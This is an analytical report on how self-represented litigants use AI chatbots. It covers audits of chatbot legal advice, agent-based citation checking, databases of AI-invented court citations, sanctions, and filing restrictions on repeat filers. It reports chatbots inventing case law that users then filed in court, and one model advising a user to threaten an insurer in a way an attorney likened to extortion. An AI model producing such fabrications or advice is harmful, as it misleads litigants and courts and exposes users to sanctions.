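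The models did better when the researchers told them to ask about missing facts. When required to ask, the best model, Claude Opus 5, asked at least one useful question within two tries in 74% of cases. Another model simulated the users and may have answered more clearly than real people would. After these exchanges, the models' predictions of the verdicts were still on average about 24% less accurate, in relative terms, than with the complete conversation. So litigants can probably get better advice by asking a chatbot to question them first, but they won't get all the benefit of a lawyer's interview.

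American lawyers noticed the same weakness. In *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice*, Escher, Elliott and colleagues (2026) turned 65 court cases about unlicensed legal help into conversations and ran them through 23 chatbots. By their count, 58.4% of the responses gave the kind of advice that the courts had reserved for lawyers. Four attorneys then each reviewed ten conversations in their own field.

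The attorneys found that the chatbots often answered the question without finding out what the person needed. They did not ask people hurt in car accidents about neurological injuries, although clients often mention only broken bones. When homeowners asked how to stop a foreclosure sale, several models suggested ways to block it, such as filing for bankruptcy. A foreclosure attorney said a lawyer would first ask about the homeowner's finances, because delaying the sale might only help if it gave the homeowner time to sell the house for more. In an injury case, one older model advised threatening to report the insurer to regulators, which an attorney said might count as extortion.

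Chatbots told users to see a lawyer in 81.0% of responses overall, but one OpenAI model did so in only 38.8%. The referral rate also fell by a median of 12.6 percentage points between a user's first and second messages. Newer models seemed to refer people less often, although that trend could be due to chance.

The panel was small, with only four attorneys. They compared the chatbots with competent lawyers, but many self-represented people would otherwise have no help. An answer that misses a possible injury may be poor legal service but still leave someone better informed. The audit cannot show how often that happens, because nobody acted on the advice.

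### Studies of real users

Very few experiments have tested chatbots with people who lack legal training. The closest study is a small pilot for *LexPilot*, with eight law students and eight students from other subjects. They read about a real case for two minutes, then described it from memory to an imagined legal assistant as if they were the plaintiff. The law students included 86.6% of the key details, and the others 68.1%, in messages of similar length. A real plaintiff would remember her own case better but still might not know which details to mention.

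The other studies observed people without testing whether AI helped them. In 2023, a Czech legal aid group let the public ask GPT-4 questions, and 1,252 people sent 3,847 queries. The resulting paper, *LLMs & Legal Aid* (2025), analyzes what they asked but not whether the answers were correct.

*Credible, Not Always Correct* (Owens, Çetinkaya and colleagues, 2026) collected 153 Reddit accounts by people who had used AI for real legal problems. A minority described checking the advice, for example by asking another chatbot or other Reddit users. Some of the others may have checked without saying so, and people who post on Reddit may not be typical. The study therefore gives a reason for concern but no reliable estimate of how many litigants verify what they file.

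None of this shows whether people who use a chatbot file better complaints, meet more deadlines or win more often than similar people who don't. Benchmarks can't measure this, because the result depends on what people type, which answers they believe and what they do next.

### Five kinds of citation error

Checking citations is one task that software might take over. Liu and colleagues sorted the errors in real court filings into five types. The table also shows how many errors of each type GPT-5 found when it could search legal databases and the web.

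| Type of error | Example | Found by GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nonexistent case | The volume and page match no decision | 100% |
| Mismatched name | "Boone v. Vinson" with the reference for *Cinel v. Connick* | 100% |
| Wrong page | The case is right, but the passage is on page 514, not 511 | 52.8% |
| Misquotation | The judge wrote "falls within," but the brief quotes "resides within" | 95.2% |
| Misrepresented content | A real case that does not support the point | 83.2% |

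To test systems that check legal texts for errors, the researchers built a set of 1,300 short texts. They took 1,000 excerpts from federal appeal briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, before lawyers had chatbots, and inserted errors into half of them. The other 300 texts were AI-written case summaries, most of which were wrong. The researchers used 390 texts from the set for the final test.

GPT-5 worked as an agent that chose its own next step. It would list the citations in an excerpt, look one up, open the opinion, search it for the quotation and record whether the citation seemed correct. It took 15.3 steps per excerpt on average, with a limit of 30. Texts in the whole set average about 3.5 citations, so GPT-5 took roughly four steps per citation. At that rate, a brief with 50 citations might need more than 200 steps.

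### Why most of GPT-5's flags were false alarms

GPT-5 found 84.4% of the errors, a measure called recall. Its F1 score was only 55.0%. F1 combines recall (*R*) with precision (*P*), the share of flagged passages that really contain an error:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}, \quad \text{so} \quad P = \frac{F_1 R}{2R - F_1} = \frac{0.550 \times 0.844}{1.688 - 0.550} \approx 0.41$$

For every 100 errors, GPT-5 would catch about 84 and also raise about 122 false alarms. These figures match the paper's reported precision of 40.8%, which covers the same test excerpts and flags as its recall.

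The researchers also tested Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with the newer Opus 4.8 model and similar search tools.

| System | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 without search | 36.9% | 58.2% | 45.2% |
| GPT-5 with search | 40.8% | 84.4% | 55.0% |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | 76.1% | 62.8% | 68.8% |

Opus 4.8 would raise only about 20 false alarms for every 100 errors, but it would miss 37 of the errors. A litigant checking her own brief might prefer GPT-5, because a false alarm takes her a few minutes to check and a missed error could bring a penalty. A court screening thousands of filings would probably prefer Opus, since each false alarm takes up staff time and casts suspicion on an honest filer.

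Both systems would probably have lower precision in practice, because about a quarter of the citations in the full set contained errors, far more than in a typical filing. If 5% of citations contained errors and the systems mistakenly flagged correct ones as often as in the test, about one in ten of GPT-5's flags would be right, compared with about one in three of Opus 4.8's. These estimates are rough because one citation can receive several flags.

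Some of GPT-5's mistakes look fixable. Of the missed errors that the researchers examined, GPT-5 missed 36.7% because it ran out of steps, sometimes after repeating the same search. It missed others because its output was broken or it stopped too early. GPT-5 also found more than ten of the lawyers' own typos in the original briefs, such as "216 F.3d 659" for "276 F.3d 659." The researchers corrected the answer key so that these findings would not count as false alarms.

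### What a free lookup can catch

A self-represented litigant can check for the first two types of error herself using CourtListener, a free database run by the nonprofit Free Law Project. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes the database's lookup page. The user pastes in a citation, and the page takes her to the matching case. If nothing matches, the case may not exist. If a case with a different name appears, the citation is wrong. The page checks one citation at a time, but developers can use a related service to check a whole brief against more than 18 million citations. Users can also connect some chatbots to CourtListener so that the chatbots search real cases before answering.

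Detecting the other three types of error requires the text of the opinion. A reader has to locate the passage to catch a wrong page number or a misquotation, and has to understand what the court decided to catch a misrepresented case. Understanding the decision is much harder without legal training. Confirming that a case exists can even mislead litigants, who may then assume that it supports them.

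A correctly described case can also be useless if a higher court has since overturned it. Lawyers check for this with a citator, a service that tracks how later decisions treated a case. Hicks notes that citators come with paid research subscriptions, although Free Law Project is building a free one. Even the strongest models sometimes give up a point that a litigant needs to win, and checking her brief against a database won't reveal that mistake.

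Free databases also have gaps. Of the 27,949 distinct citations that Liu and colleagues collected from appeal briefs, CourtListener could not find 2,854, or about 10%, mostly because those citations used numbering from the commercial databases Westlaw and Lexis. A failed lookup therefore doesn't prove that a case is invented. Suppose a chatbot invents 7 of every 100 cases it cites and CourtListener cannot find a tenth of the real ones. About 16 of the 100 lookups would then fail, including 9 for real cases. Chatbots may cite well-known cases more often than appeal lawyers do, which would reduce the number of false alarms.

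AI checkers also wrongly flagged correct citations that CourtListener could not find. Of the 132 such citations in the test excerpts, Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 65.9% and GPT-5 flagged 25.0%. GPT-5 did better because it more often looked for other evidence, such as a later opinion that cited the same case. It found only about half of the wrong-page errors, partly because many free copies lack page numbers.

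A lawyer with a Westlaw subscription can settle most of these doubts in a minute. Someone without a subscription may have to pay up to $100 for a single search, according to Liu and colleagues, or leave out a real case that would have helped. Some public law libraries offer free access, but only in person during opening hours.

Canada has reduced this disadvantage with CanLII, a free national database with nearly complete coverage of decisions since 2001. An Ontario tribunal could reasonably say that checking whether a case exists takes only "a simple search on CanLII." However, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson point out in *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* that CanLII does not let AI agents search it. Canadian litigants therefore still have to check each case by hand.

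## Fabricated citations in court filings and the penalties for them

By late November 2026, a public database listed 2,334 court decisions about material that AI had invented, usually citations to cases that do not exist. In the United States, about six in ten of these decisions involve people without lawyers. Judges usually only warn these litigants, and the heavier penalties they sometimes impose probably deter few others.

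### What the database includes

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the French business school HEC Paris, started the database in April 2025 to find out whether invented citations were a real problem. He finds cases through referrals, targeted searches and automated extraction, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* lists a decision if the judge discusses a party's use of AI more than in passing and finds or implies that the party relied on invented material. An opponent's accusation is not normally enough, though Charlotin makes a few exceptions. A decision can be listed even if the judge imposed no penalty. The list also covers false quotations and real cases that a party has misdescribed. When Demir consulted it in the autumn, it had 2,203 entries, and in 933 of them someone had cited a real authority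 for a point it does not support.

The first famous case was *Mata v. Avianca*, in which a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 in June 2023 over a brief that cited decisions ChatGPT had made up. People without lawyers were already making the same mistake. In May 2023 the Court of Appeal of Western Australia dismissed the appeal of a Mr. Nash, who wanted his criminal case moved to another state. The court noted that the authorities he cited to support the move were fictitious and that he may have had help from a program such as ChatGPT.

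The mix of lawyers and self-represented people differs between countries. Vaquill, a legal data vendor, counted the American entries in Charlotin's list. The barrister Matthew Lee (2026) classifies a separate British collection in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (he is not the Lee who wrote about mortgage servicers). Macintosh Zheng (2026) searched published Canadian decisions from January 2024 to March 2026 for *Fictitious case law a systemic problem in Canadian courts*.

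| Country and date of count | Decisions or entries | Self-represented | Lawyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, October 2026 | 1,492 | 59% | 39% |
| United Kingdom, October 2026 | 100 | 64% | 18% |
| Canada, March 2026 | 111 | 78% | not reported |

These shares do not show that people without lawyers invent citations more often than lawyers do. That comparison would require knowing how many papers each group writes with AI. The shares also depend on which courts publish their decisions. About 60% of the British entries come from tribunals for matters such as employment, tax and immigration, where many people appear without a lawyer.

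### Why the count is not a rate

A fabricated citation reaches the database only if the opponent or the judge notices it, the judge writes about it and Charlotin finds the decision. Suppose that someone notices half of the filings with fabricated citations, judges write about half of those, and Charlotin finds 80% of the resulting decisions. If *F* is the number of filings with fabricated citations, then

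$$F \times 0.5 \times 0.5 \times 0.8 = 2{,}334, \quad \text{so} \quad F = 11{,}670$$

These percentages are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. Even a correct value of *F* would not give an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings people write with AI.

Other counts suggest that Charlotin finds a large part of what American legal publishers find. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reports that his list had 1,058 American cases in early June, when the two main commercial databases, Lexis and Westlaw, had put warning labels on 889 and 797 decisions discussing such citations. But all three counts depend on judges writing about the citations and on their decisions being available. About 720 of Charlotin's American cases came from federal courts and only about 340 from state courts, although state courts handle most civil litigation. It's unlikely that federal litigants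 invent citations that much more often, but written rulings from state trial courts are much harder to find.

The lists also contain errors that AI may not have caused. In 29 of the 111 Canadian decisions, the court did not establish where the false citations came from. Matthew Lee warns that an entry in his collection does not prove that anyone used AI. People occasionally made up citations before chatbots existed, and Liu and colleagues point to an American example from 2009.

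Charlotin told Robert that he doesn't think "there are that many cases, all things considered." The reported cases are few compared with the number of lawsuits. Self-represented people account for 885 of the American entries since 2023, while in fiscal year 2025 alone they took part in 41,490 non-prisoner federal cases. Even if all 885 entries had come from federal courts that year, they would represent only about 2% of those cases. Unreported errors could be much more numerous, and even the reported ones are not fully counted. Macintosh Zheng's Canadian total of 211 fictitious cases leaves out those in 54 of the 111 decisions, which did not identify the false citations.

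### Penalties, from a warning to dismissal

Most self-represented people whose false citations come to light pay nothing. Of the 50 most recent decisions in a copy of Charlotin's database from the end of May 2026, 30 involved self-represented litigants. Fourteen of the 30 received a warning or an admonishment, and the entries for another eight show no consequence. Judges ordered only three to pay money, and the largest amount was $1,000. The decisions come from several countries, and some penalties may have followed later.

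American federal courts impose penalties mainly under Rule 11, which requires anyone who signs a court paper to first make a reasonable inquiry into its law and facts. A penalty may be no heavier than necessary to deter the litigant, or others in a similar position, from doing the same thing. A judge who raises the problem without a request from the other side must give the litigant a chance to explain before imposing a penalty, usually through an "order to show cause." Federal judges also have an inherent power to punish bad faith, and state courts have their own rules. The table gives an example of each kind of penalty, all involving people without lawyers.

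| Penalty | Case | Court and date | Invented cases | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | *Hodges v. McGough Enterprises* | Federal trial court, New York, May 2026 | 5 | Warning only |
| Striking the paper | *Sinkova v. Canada* | Federal Court of Canada, May 2026 | 6 | Written argument removed from the record |
| Costs to the opponent | *Kruse v. Karlen* | Missouri Court of Appeals, February 2024 | 22 | $10,000 to the opponent, appeal dismissed |
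| Fine | *Guo v. Meade Motorcars* | Ohio Court of Appeals, May 2026 | 5 | $100 |
| Dismissal | *Najafpir v. Wells Fargo* | Federal trial court, California, April 2026 | 1 | Claim dismissed for good |

**Warnings.** A judge needs no special power to point out a false citation and tell the litigant not to do it again. Rule 11 also allows nonmonetary orders, such as one in Missouri that requires a litigant to submit a certification with every future filing. Appeals courts sometimes use a single case to warn everyone. In *Williams v. Kirch* (2025), a man appealing a small-claims judgment cited several nonexistent cases, including a supposed Supreme Court decision. He lost, and the Indiana Court of Appeals added a section to its opinion telling litigants and lawyers to verify their citations.

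The most prominent warning of this kind is the Seventh Circuit's *Jones v. Kankakee County Sheriff's Department* (2026), decided in January by the federal appeals court for Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin. Solomon Jones, a civil rights plaintiff, had attributed quotations to two cases that do not contain them. He denied using AI, according to The Indiana Lawyer's *AI use by pro se litigants presents challenges for courts*. The court still sent his case back to the trial court. *7th Circ. Cautions Pro Se Litigants To Avoid AI-Induced Errors* (Bott, 2026) reports that the judges saw "great promise" in AI for people who cannot afford a lawyer, but held that these litigants must still avoid misrepresentations in their filings. Because this duty concerns accuracy and honesty, a litigant can break it even without using AI.

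English courts have also been lenient with people who did not know their citations were false. In *Harber v HMRC* (2023), a woman contesting a tax penalty gave the tribunal nine invented decisions. The tribunal accepted that she had not known they were false or how to check them. She lost her appeal on its merits but received no penalty for the citations.

**Striking the paper.** Courts control their own records and can refuse to consider a paper that breaks their rules. The litigant pays no money, but she may lose the chance to have her argument considered. In *Sinkova*, an immigration case, the Canadian court removed the applicant's entire memorandum, which is the written legal argument. The Eleventh Circuit, another American federal appeals court, struck only part of a brief in *Downing v. Brown* (May 2026), which contained an invented case and a false quotation. The next day, in *Arron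 v. Custer*, a federal judge in Ohio treated a doubtful citation as unverified and left the rest of the paper in place.

Under Rule 11, a judge can make the signer pay the other side's legal fees only if the other side asks. The opponent must first send the signer the request and wait 21 days, during which the signer can avoid this penalty by withdrawing the paper. A litigant who promptly admits the mistake is much safer than one who defends it. Appeals courts can award money for a frivolous appeal under separate rules, as the Missouri Court of Appeals did in *Kruse*.

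*The Dawn of the "AI Judge"?* (Browning, 2025) describes a suit over unpaid wages in which a graphic designer won a judgment of about $311,000 and the defendant, Karlen, appealed without a lawyer. Only two of the 24 cases in Karlen's brief were real, and neither supported his argument. He apologized and explained that he had paid an online "consultant" to write the brief for less than one percent of what a lawyer would charge. The court dismissed the appeal and ordered him to pay $10,000 toward his opponent's fees.

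In Canada, England and Australia, the losing side often must pay some of the winner's legal costs, so a judge can punish a false citation by adjusting that amount. In May 2026, the Federal Court of Canada ordered a woman in a dispute with the tax agency to pay C$100 after she relied on one fabricated citation.

A fine under Rule 11 goes to the court, so no opponent has to ask for it or prove what the false citations cost. Fines do not closely track the number of false citations. The Ohio court in *Guo* fined a man $100 for five cases that the chatbot DeepSeek had invented. On the same day, a federal judge in Indiana imposed a $1,000 penalty in *Maxwell v. Michael* for one invented case and one false quotation.

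Earlier warnings seem to matter more. In August 2025 a federal judge in Michigan told Paul Kimmel, who was defending himself against a tax company, to verify his citations. He kept filing misleading papers, and in December she imposed $2,900 in sanctions, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *$2900 in Sanctions for AI Hallucinations in Filings by Self-Represented Litigant* (2025). Fines on lawyers are usually larger. Vaquill calculates a median of $3,000 for American lawyers who had to pay anything, including the other side's legal fees.

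**Dismissal.** A federal judge may dismiss a case under Rule 41(b) if the plaintiff disobeys the court's rules or orders. A judge may also dismiss a case under the court's inherent power to punish bad faith. Courts treat dismissal as a last resort. The dismissal in *Najafpir* was "with prejudice," so the plaintiff cannot bring the claim again.

The database does not show whether the false citation caused that dismissal, and in other cases it was clearly not the only reason. Karlen's brief in Missouri also lacked an appendix, a proper statement of facts and the required list of the trial court's errors. In *Esquivel v. Kendrick* (2023), a federal appeals court dismissed a self-represented man's civil rights appeal partly because he had cited nonexistent cases. Since judges dismiss most self-represented cases anyway, counting every dismissal in the database as a penalty would make courts look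 much harsher than they are.

### Should people without lawyers get more lenient treatment?

New York's state judges have mostly been lenient with non-lawyers. Bloomberg Law's *NY Judges Go Easy on AI Mistakes When They Come From Non-Lawyers* (2026) counted at least 13 cases in the year to February 2026 in which those judges issued warnings or sanctions over false citations or quotations. Six involved self-represented litigants, none of whom received a large fine.

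The main argument for leniency is that people without legal training often do not know that a chatbot can invent a case. Macintosh Zheng argues that a confident, well-formatted list of citations gives them no reason to suspect it. Making them certify that their citations are real would not help, because they would sign in good faith. Zheng has an interest in the problem because he is developing a citation checker, but his argument doesn't depend on his data. Riana Pfefferkorn, who analyzed Charlotin's database for Stanford, blames the tools, calling it "a scandal that so many have been betrayed by them" (quoted in Willison, 2025).

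The same fine hurts a poor person more than a rich one. More than a third of self-represented federal plaintiffs could not afford even the filing fee, and a $500 fine for a mistake may make such a person abandon a good claim. Under the official notes to Rule 11, judges should consider whether the person has legal training and how large a penalty would deter someone with that person's means.

The argument against leniency is that someone still has to check the filing. If the filer doesn't, Liu and colleagues observe, the job passes to the opposing lawyer, the judge's clerks or the judge. The opponent may be an individual rather than a corporation with a large legal budget. In *Kruse* it was a worker seeking her wages, and even after the $10,000 award she may have had to pay some of the cost of answering the appeal.

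False citations can also mislead people outside the case. In 2023, a judge attached an invented airline decision to an order as an example. Westlaw and Lexis both initially loaded its text as though it were law, with links to other invented cases, according to UNC Law Library. They fixed this within days, and only one other court has cited the fake decision since, as a warning. This harm has been small so far, while the cost to opponents arises in nearly every case.

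Courts also stress that whoever signs a filing is responsible for its citations. internetcases' *Pro se litigant cited AI hallucinated cases but court found no harm* covers a July 2025 bankruptcy case in Oregon. The judge held that both lawyers and self-represented people must personally verify that a cited case supports their argument, but she imposed no sanction because she was already dismissing the case for other reasons.

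Oscar Brownfield, the plaintiff whom an Oklahoma judge fined $500 over fictitious cases, tried to get the fine removed. He relied on precedents that favor lenient treatment of people without lawyers, but his request failed in April 2026, Bloomberg Government reports. Those precedents are a weak basis for excusing a false citation, because liberal construction excuses clumsy wording, while an invented case gives the judge false information about the law.

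The two sides disagree less than it seems, because the case for leniency is strong mainly when a litigant did not know that chatbots invent cases. It is weak once a judge has told her, and Kimmel could not plausibly claim ignorance after August 2025. A warning for a first mistake and a modest payment for a repeated one would respect both arguments, and most judges already do roughly this. But this approach leaves the first opponent without compensation. A judge could reduce that problem by ordering the litigant to pay a small part of the opponent's actual costs, if she can afford it, instead of a fine to the court.

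Penalties should also depend on the kind of error. A litigant can check for free whether most cases exist, so it is fair to expect her to do so after a warning. Judging whether a real case supports her argument takes legal skill, and lawyers get this wrong too.

### Do the penalties deter anyone?

The number of new decisions rose quickly through 2025 and has fallen in 2026. In December 2025 Bloomberg Government reported that Charlotin's list had 712 entries and was growing by five or six a day, or roughly 460 to 550 a quarter. Robert gives his later figures as 462 decisions in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth.

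Part of this decline will probably disappear as Charlotin finds more decisions. His list grew by 150 entries between October 10 and late November, but only 117 entries date from the fourth quarter, so at least 33 of the additions must be older decisions. Something similar happened in the spring. In May he told Scientific American (*AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them*) that the number of decisions had levelled off at 350 to 400 a quarter, but his count for the first quarter is now well above that.

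Fabricated citations show no sign of declining outside the United States either. Macintosh Zheng found 7 Canadian decisions in 2024, 80 in 2025 and 24 in the first ten weeks of 2026, a pace of about 125 a year. The British collection had 76 entries when Lee (2026) reviewed it in early September in *76 UK Cases of AI Hallucinated/False Citations*, and 100 eight weeks later. Matthew Lee admits he was wrong to expect better technology to solve the problem by now.

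Still, AI use has been growing, so even a stable number of decisions would suggest that false citations are becoming rarer in AI-written papers. The number of recorded decisions fell by 19% between the first and third quarters. If the number of court papers written with AI grew by 30% over the same months (an invented figure), reported errors per AI-written paper would have fallen by 37%.

Charlotin mostly credits better AI models and tools. That explanation is plausible but uncertain, because the newest version of ChatGPT that Liu and colleagues tested did worse than the best earlier one. Judges may also have stopped writing about an error that no longer surprises them, and the remaining errors may be harder to spot. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) quotes a federal appeals court's observation that the problem now often appears as false quotations or false statements of law. Finding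 those errors requires reading the cited opinion.

Cases involving lawyers offer weak evidence that penalties are not driving the fall. If they were, the fall should appear first among lawyers, who read about sanctions in the legal press and can lose their license over a false citation. But by mid-October, Vaquill had counted 361 American entries from 2026 involving lawyers, 60% more than the 225 from all earlier years. In the database as a whole, 2026 decisions outnumbered earlier ones by only about 35% when Demir consulted it. Pfefferkorn also notes that lawyers kept filing false citations despite court orders, formal ethics opinions and training courses. The evidence is weak because judges may simply be more willing to write about a lawyer's mistake than a layperson's.

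Penalties are even less likely to deter people without lawyers, because few of them hear about the penalties. Most of the AI-flagged complaints in Cohen-Sasson's study came from apparent first-time filers, who have never read a court order and so learn nothing from fines in other people's cases. Those who do know the odds have little to fear from a fine alone. Suppose that half of false citations are discovered, that one in ten of the people responsible has to pay, and that the average payment is $400. The expected cost of not checking is then $20, and most people value the afternoon they would spend checking at far more than that. A litigant has a better reason to check if she knows that a judge may stop trusting everything else she files.

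Penalties could still stop the same person from citing fabricated cases again, but the evidence on this is one-sided. Kimmel ignored a warning, and in May 2026 a federal judge in New Mexico warned the plaintiff in *Lowrey v. City of Rio Rancho* for a second time. Liu and colleagues cite judges who raised penalties because lighter ones had not worked. These sources don't include people who started checking their citations after a warning, because judges rarely write about correct citations. To measure the effect, researchers would have to check the later filings of everyone who received a warning.

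Experiments on other tasks suggest that warnings work best when they are specific. Scientific American describes a Boston University study in which researchers told students that ChatGPT often summarizes academic sources inaccurately and struggles with complex math. The warned students checked the summaries significantly more often but did not check the math more often, partly because some already trusted AI with math and they were short of time. In an experiment at the Wharton School, cash rewards for correct answers and feedback on each answer made people less likely to accept wrong answers from AI, though many still did.

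The students in Boston received a warning before they started work, but most litigants receive one from a judge only after a false citation is in the record, when it can prevent only further errors. Telling people when they first file that chatbots invent court cases would probably prevent more errors than fining one of them months later, though no court has published a test of this.

*How Do You Solve a Problem Like Hallucinations?* (Lawyer Ex Machina, 2026) includes two proposals that would help in other ways. Shay Elbaum suggests requiring anyone who cites an unpublished decision to attach a copy. A litigant would then have to look for the decision and might discover that it does not exist, although a chatbot can also invent the text of an opinion. Oliver Roberts suggests that courts report every AI-related sanction to the federal courts' administrative office. This would fill gaps in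 Charlotin's list but still miss errors that nobody noticed. A court could find those by checking every citation in a random sample of its filings each year, which would finally give an error rate and show whether it is falling.

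## Orders that restrict repeat filers

A judge who expects a litigant to keep filing baseless papers can issue a filing restriction order, which requires the litigant to get permission before filing anything more. Fines and striking papers, by contrast, deal with what has already been filed. For most of these orders, the judge needs a record of past abuse. They work well against someone who has sued dozens of times, but they are less useful against much of the recent increase in filings, which comes from first-time litigants and from extra papers within a single case.

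### The federal test

Federal courts can restrict repeat filers under the All Writs Act, 28 U.S.C. § 1651, which lets them issue orders "necessary or appropriate in aid of their respective jurisdictions," and under their inherent authority to control their own proceedings. Neither source defines how much abuse justifies a restriction, so the appeals courts have created tests. The Ninth Circuit's test, from *De Long v. Hennessey* (1990), has four steps.

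In August, a federal judge in Alaska moved to restrict filings by a woman named Lewis, who had filed 71 federal cases in a year without a lawyer (Alaska News, *Federal judge moves to restrict filings by plaintiff who brought 71 lawsuits*, 2026). The article does not mention AI.

1. The judge must give the person notice and a chance to respond. Judge Sharon Gleason gave Lewis 30 days to explain why the court should not declare her a vexatious litigant.
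2. The judge must build an adequate record by listing the cases and motions that justify the order. Lewis had filed 63 cases in about ten weeks of 2025, and another judge had dismissed 60 of them at screening. The next summer she filed more than 60 motions to reopen closed cases in under four weeks.
3. The judge must find that the filings are frivolous or harassing, which a large number alone does not prove. Lewis had named the Air Force in more than 45 cases, although the law generally protects federal agencies from such suits, and had twice sued the judge who dismissed her earlier cases.
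4. The order must be no wider than the problem requires. Gleason's proposed order would cover every new case, motion or document, but only in Alaska's federal court.

When deciding whether to restrict a person's filings, the Second Circuit, which covers New York, Connecticut and Vermont, considers their history of lawsuits, motives, access to a lawyer and burden on others, and whether a lighter penalty would work. These factors help the judge predict whether the person "is likely to continue to abuse the judicial process and harass other parties." The U.S. Court of Federal Claims (2025) quoted that test when considering an order against a Dr. Aljindi, along with an earlier description of such orders as "an extreme remedy." Aljindi had filed another lawsuit after the court notified him that it might restrict his filings, so giving notice can lead to more filings.

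No federal test sets a minimum number of cases for restricting a filer. In *Rued v. Hudson*, the federal trial court in Minnesota put the plaintiffs on its list of restricted filers after at least four cases. But in *Ringgold-Lockhart v. County of Los Angeles* (2014), the Ninth Circuit threw out an order that rested mainly on two cases and said judges should restrict filings only as a last resort.

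### California's threshold and England's graded orders

Twelve states have laws aimed specifically at vexatious litigants, according to *Weaponized Courts* (Jacob, 2026). California passed the first in 1963. Under section 391 of its Code of Civil Procedure, a judge can declare people vexatious if, in the previous seven years, they brought at least five cases without a lawyer and lost them, or left them pending for two years or more without good reason and without a trial or hearing. Small claims do not count. Other grounds include suing again over a claim already decided and repeatedly filing baseless motions in a single case.

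A defendant can then ask for security, which is a deposit or bond to cover the defendant's expenses, including lawyers' fees. The judge orders security if the plaintiff has no reasonable probability of winning, and dismisses the case if the plaintiff does not provide it. The judge can also issue a prefiling order, which requires a vexatious litigant to get a presiding judge's permission before starting a new case without a lawyer. The presiding judge should grant permission only if the case appears to have merit and is not meant to harass or delay.

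Other states use different tests. New Hampshire requires at least three frivolous lawsuits and clear and convincing evidence that the person filed them mainly to harass. Ohio and Michigan set no minimum number of lawsuits. Their test is whether the person "habitually, persistently, and without reasonable cause" engages in vexatious conduct.

England and Wales have three levels of civil restraint order, set out in Practice Direction 3C of the Civil Procedure Rules. All depend on claims or applications (requests to the judge, like American motions) that were "totally without merit," meaning bound to fail. Judges must record that finding when they dismiss such a claim or application, so the findings add up as the case goes on.

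| Order | When a judge can make it | What then needs permission | Usual limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited | Two or more applications totally without merit | Further applications in the same case | End of the case |
| Extended | Persistent claims or applications totally without merit, in practice at least three | Claims and applications connected with the same dispute | Three years, renewable |
| General | Persistence that an extended order would not stop | Any claim or application in the named courts | Three years, renewable |

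### When the person files again

Under an order like the one Gleason proposed, a judge reads each new filing before it enters the record. If the judge refuses permission, the other side never has to respond. This saves opponents a lot of work but saves the court less, because someone still has to read the filing. If a California clerk accepts a new case by mistake, the defendant can file a notice that freezes it, and the court dismisses it unless the plaintiff gets permission within ten days. In England, an application made without permission fails automatically, and judges can make a refusal final if the person keeps asking without good reason.

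Requests for permission can become a burden too. In November 2026, a man named Perry, whom a court had already declared vexatious, asked the British Columbia Court of Appeal to let him continue challenging a single judge's refusal to hear his appeal. The court's *Recently Released Judgments* (2026) records that he lost. The Ontario Bar Association reports that an Ontario court refused to give a person previously declared a vexatious litigant more time to pursue an appeal, and began another review of the person's conduct.

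A restricted litigant can also file in another court. Lewis had filed numerous lawsuits in Alaska's state court, many against the same defendants, and Gleason's order would not apply there. Twelve states have vexatious-litigant laws, and nine of them publish lists of vexatious litigants so that judges can recognize them. North Dakota Courts' *Roster of Vexatious Litigants* (2026) gives the terms of each order. One order, from 2017, forbids a man to file new documents in existing cases unless he applies for and receives a judge's permission.

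### Orders involving AI-written filings

On November 18, 2026, a Florida appeals court restricted filings by Willie Joe Jones, a disbarred lawyer with a fraud conviction. *Disbarred attorney 'flooded' court with AI filings, panel says* (Hill, 2026) reports that he had filed more than 70 documents in a trial court since April 2025, many of them generated with AI. That is only about four a month. The appeals court told the clerk to reject further filings from him unless a Florida lawyer in good standing had signed them. "Abusive AI filing poses a serious threat to the orderly administration of justice," the judges wrote.

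Another Florida appeals court had issued such an order earlier, in a case called *Gutierrez*, according to RumbergerKirk's *Sounding Right, Being Wrong*. The court dismissed a man's appeals over his misuse of AI and barred him from filing papers about the underlying probate cases unless a Florida lawyer had reviewed and signed them.

Judge Patrick Schiltz of Minnesota scolded Donald Sauve, a 69-year-old who had sued his ex-wife, her lawyer and a state judge after his divorce, for dumping documents on the court. Sauve wrote his first complaint by hand, and the court dismissed it within a month. Three months later he sued again with help from ChatGPT and Claude, adding 50 other filings. Court staff had to read and record each one before Schiltz dismissed the case in a 14-page ruling, The Decoder reports. Schiltz ordered that any further filings from Sauve be "shredded without any additional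 notice." Sauve had brought only two suits, so the order suggests that a judge may restrict a litigant over the volume of filings in one case, even without a long history of lawsuits.

In other cases, AI use was one of several reasons for the restriction. In December 2025 a federal judge in Ohio declared a man seeking disability benefits vexatious, ordered him to pay $1,500 and imposed a three-part filing restriction. *Noting AI Fabrications, Other Issues, Judge Sanctions Pro Se Disability Claimant* (Mealey's, 2025) reports that the judge pointed to both fabricated citations and the man's repeated failure to appear. Canada's Federal Court barred a man from starting or continuing cases without permission because of his repeated complaints and lawsuits and his "AI-tainted filings," according to *Federal Court bars vexatious litigant over numerous proceedings, AI submissions* (Khan, 2026).

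Damien Charlotin, who keeps the database of fabricated citations, told Strom that many self-represented people judges penalize for using AI "are also vexatious litigants." Some of them would probably have filed large numbers of documents without a chatbot, as Lewis may have done, but AI lets them file even more.

### Limits short of a filing ban

A judge can slow down filing without requiring litigants to get permission first. The U.S. District Court for the District of New Jersey (2026) took away a plaintiff's right to submit documents electronically after he repeatedly tried to get around its rules, and warned him that further misconduct could lead to a filing restriction. Nothing in the order suggests that he used AI, but the same step would slow down someone who did, because a document that a chatbot wrote quickly would still take time to print and deliver.

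Judges can also strike individual filings. In July 2026, a federal judge in Michigan struck four whose citations sometimes supported the opposite of what the litigants claimed. The litigants had already received sanctions and repeated warnings, according to Mealey's *Judge Strikes 4 Filings After Repeated Errors, ‘Factitious Citations’* (2026).

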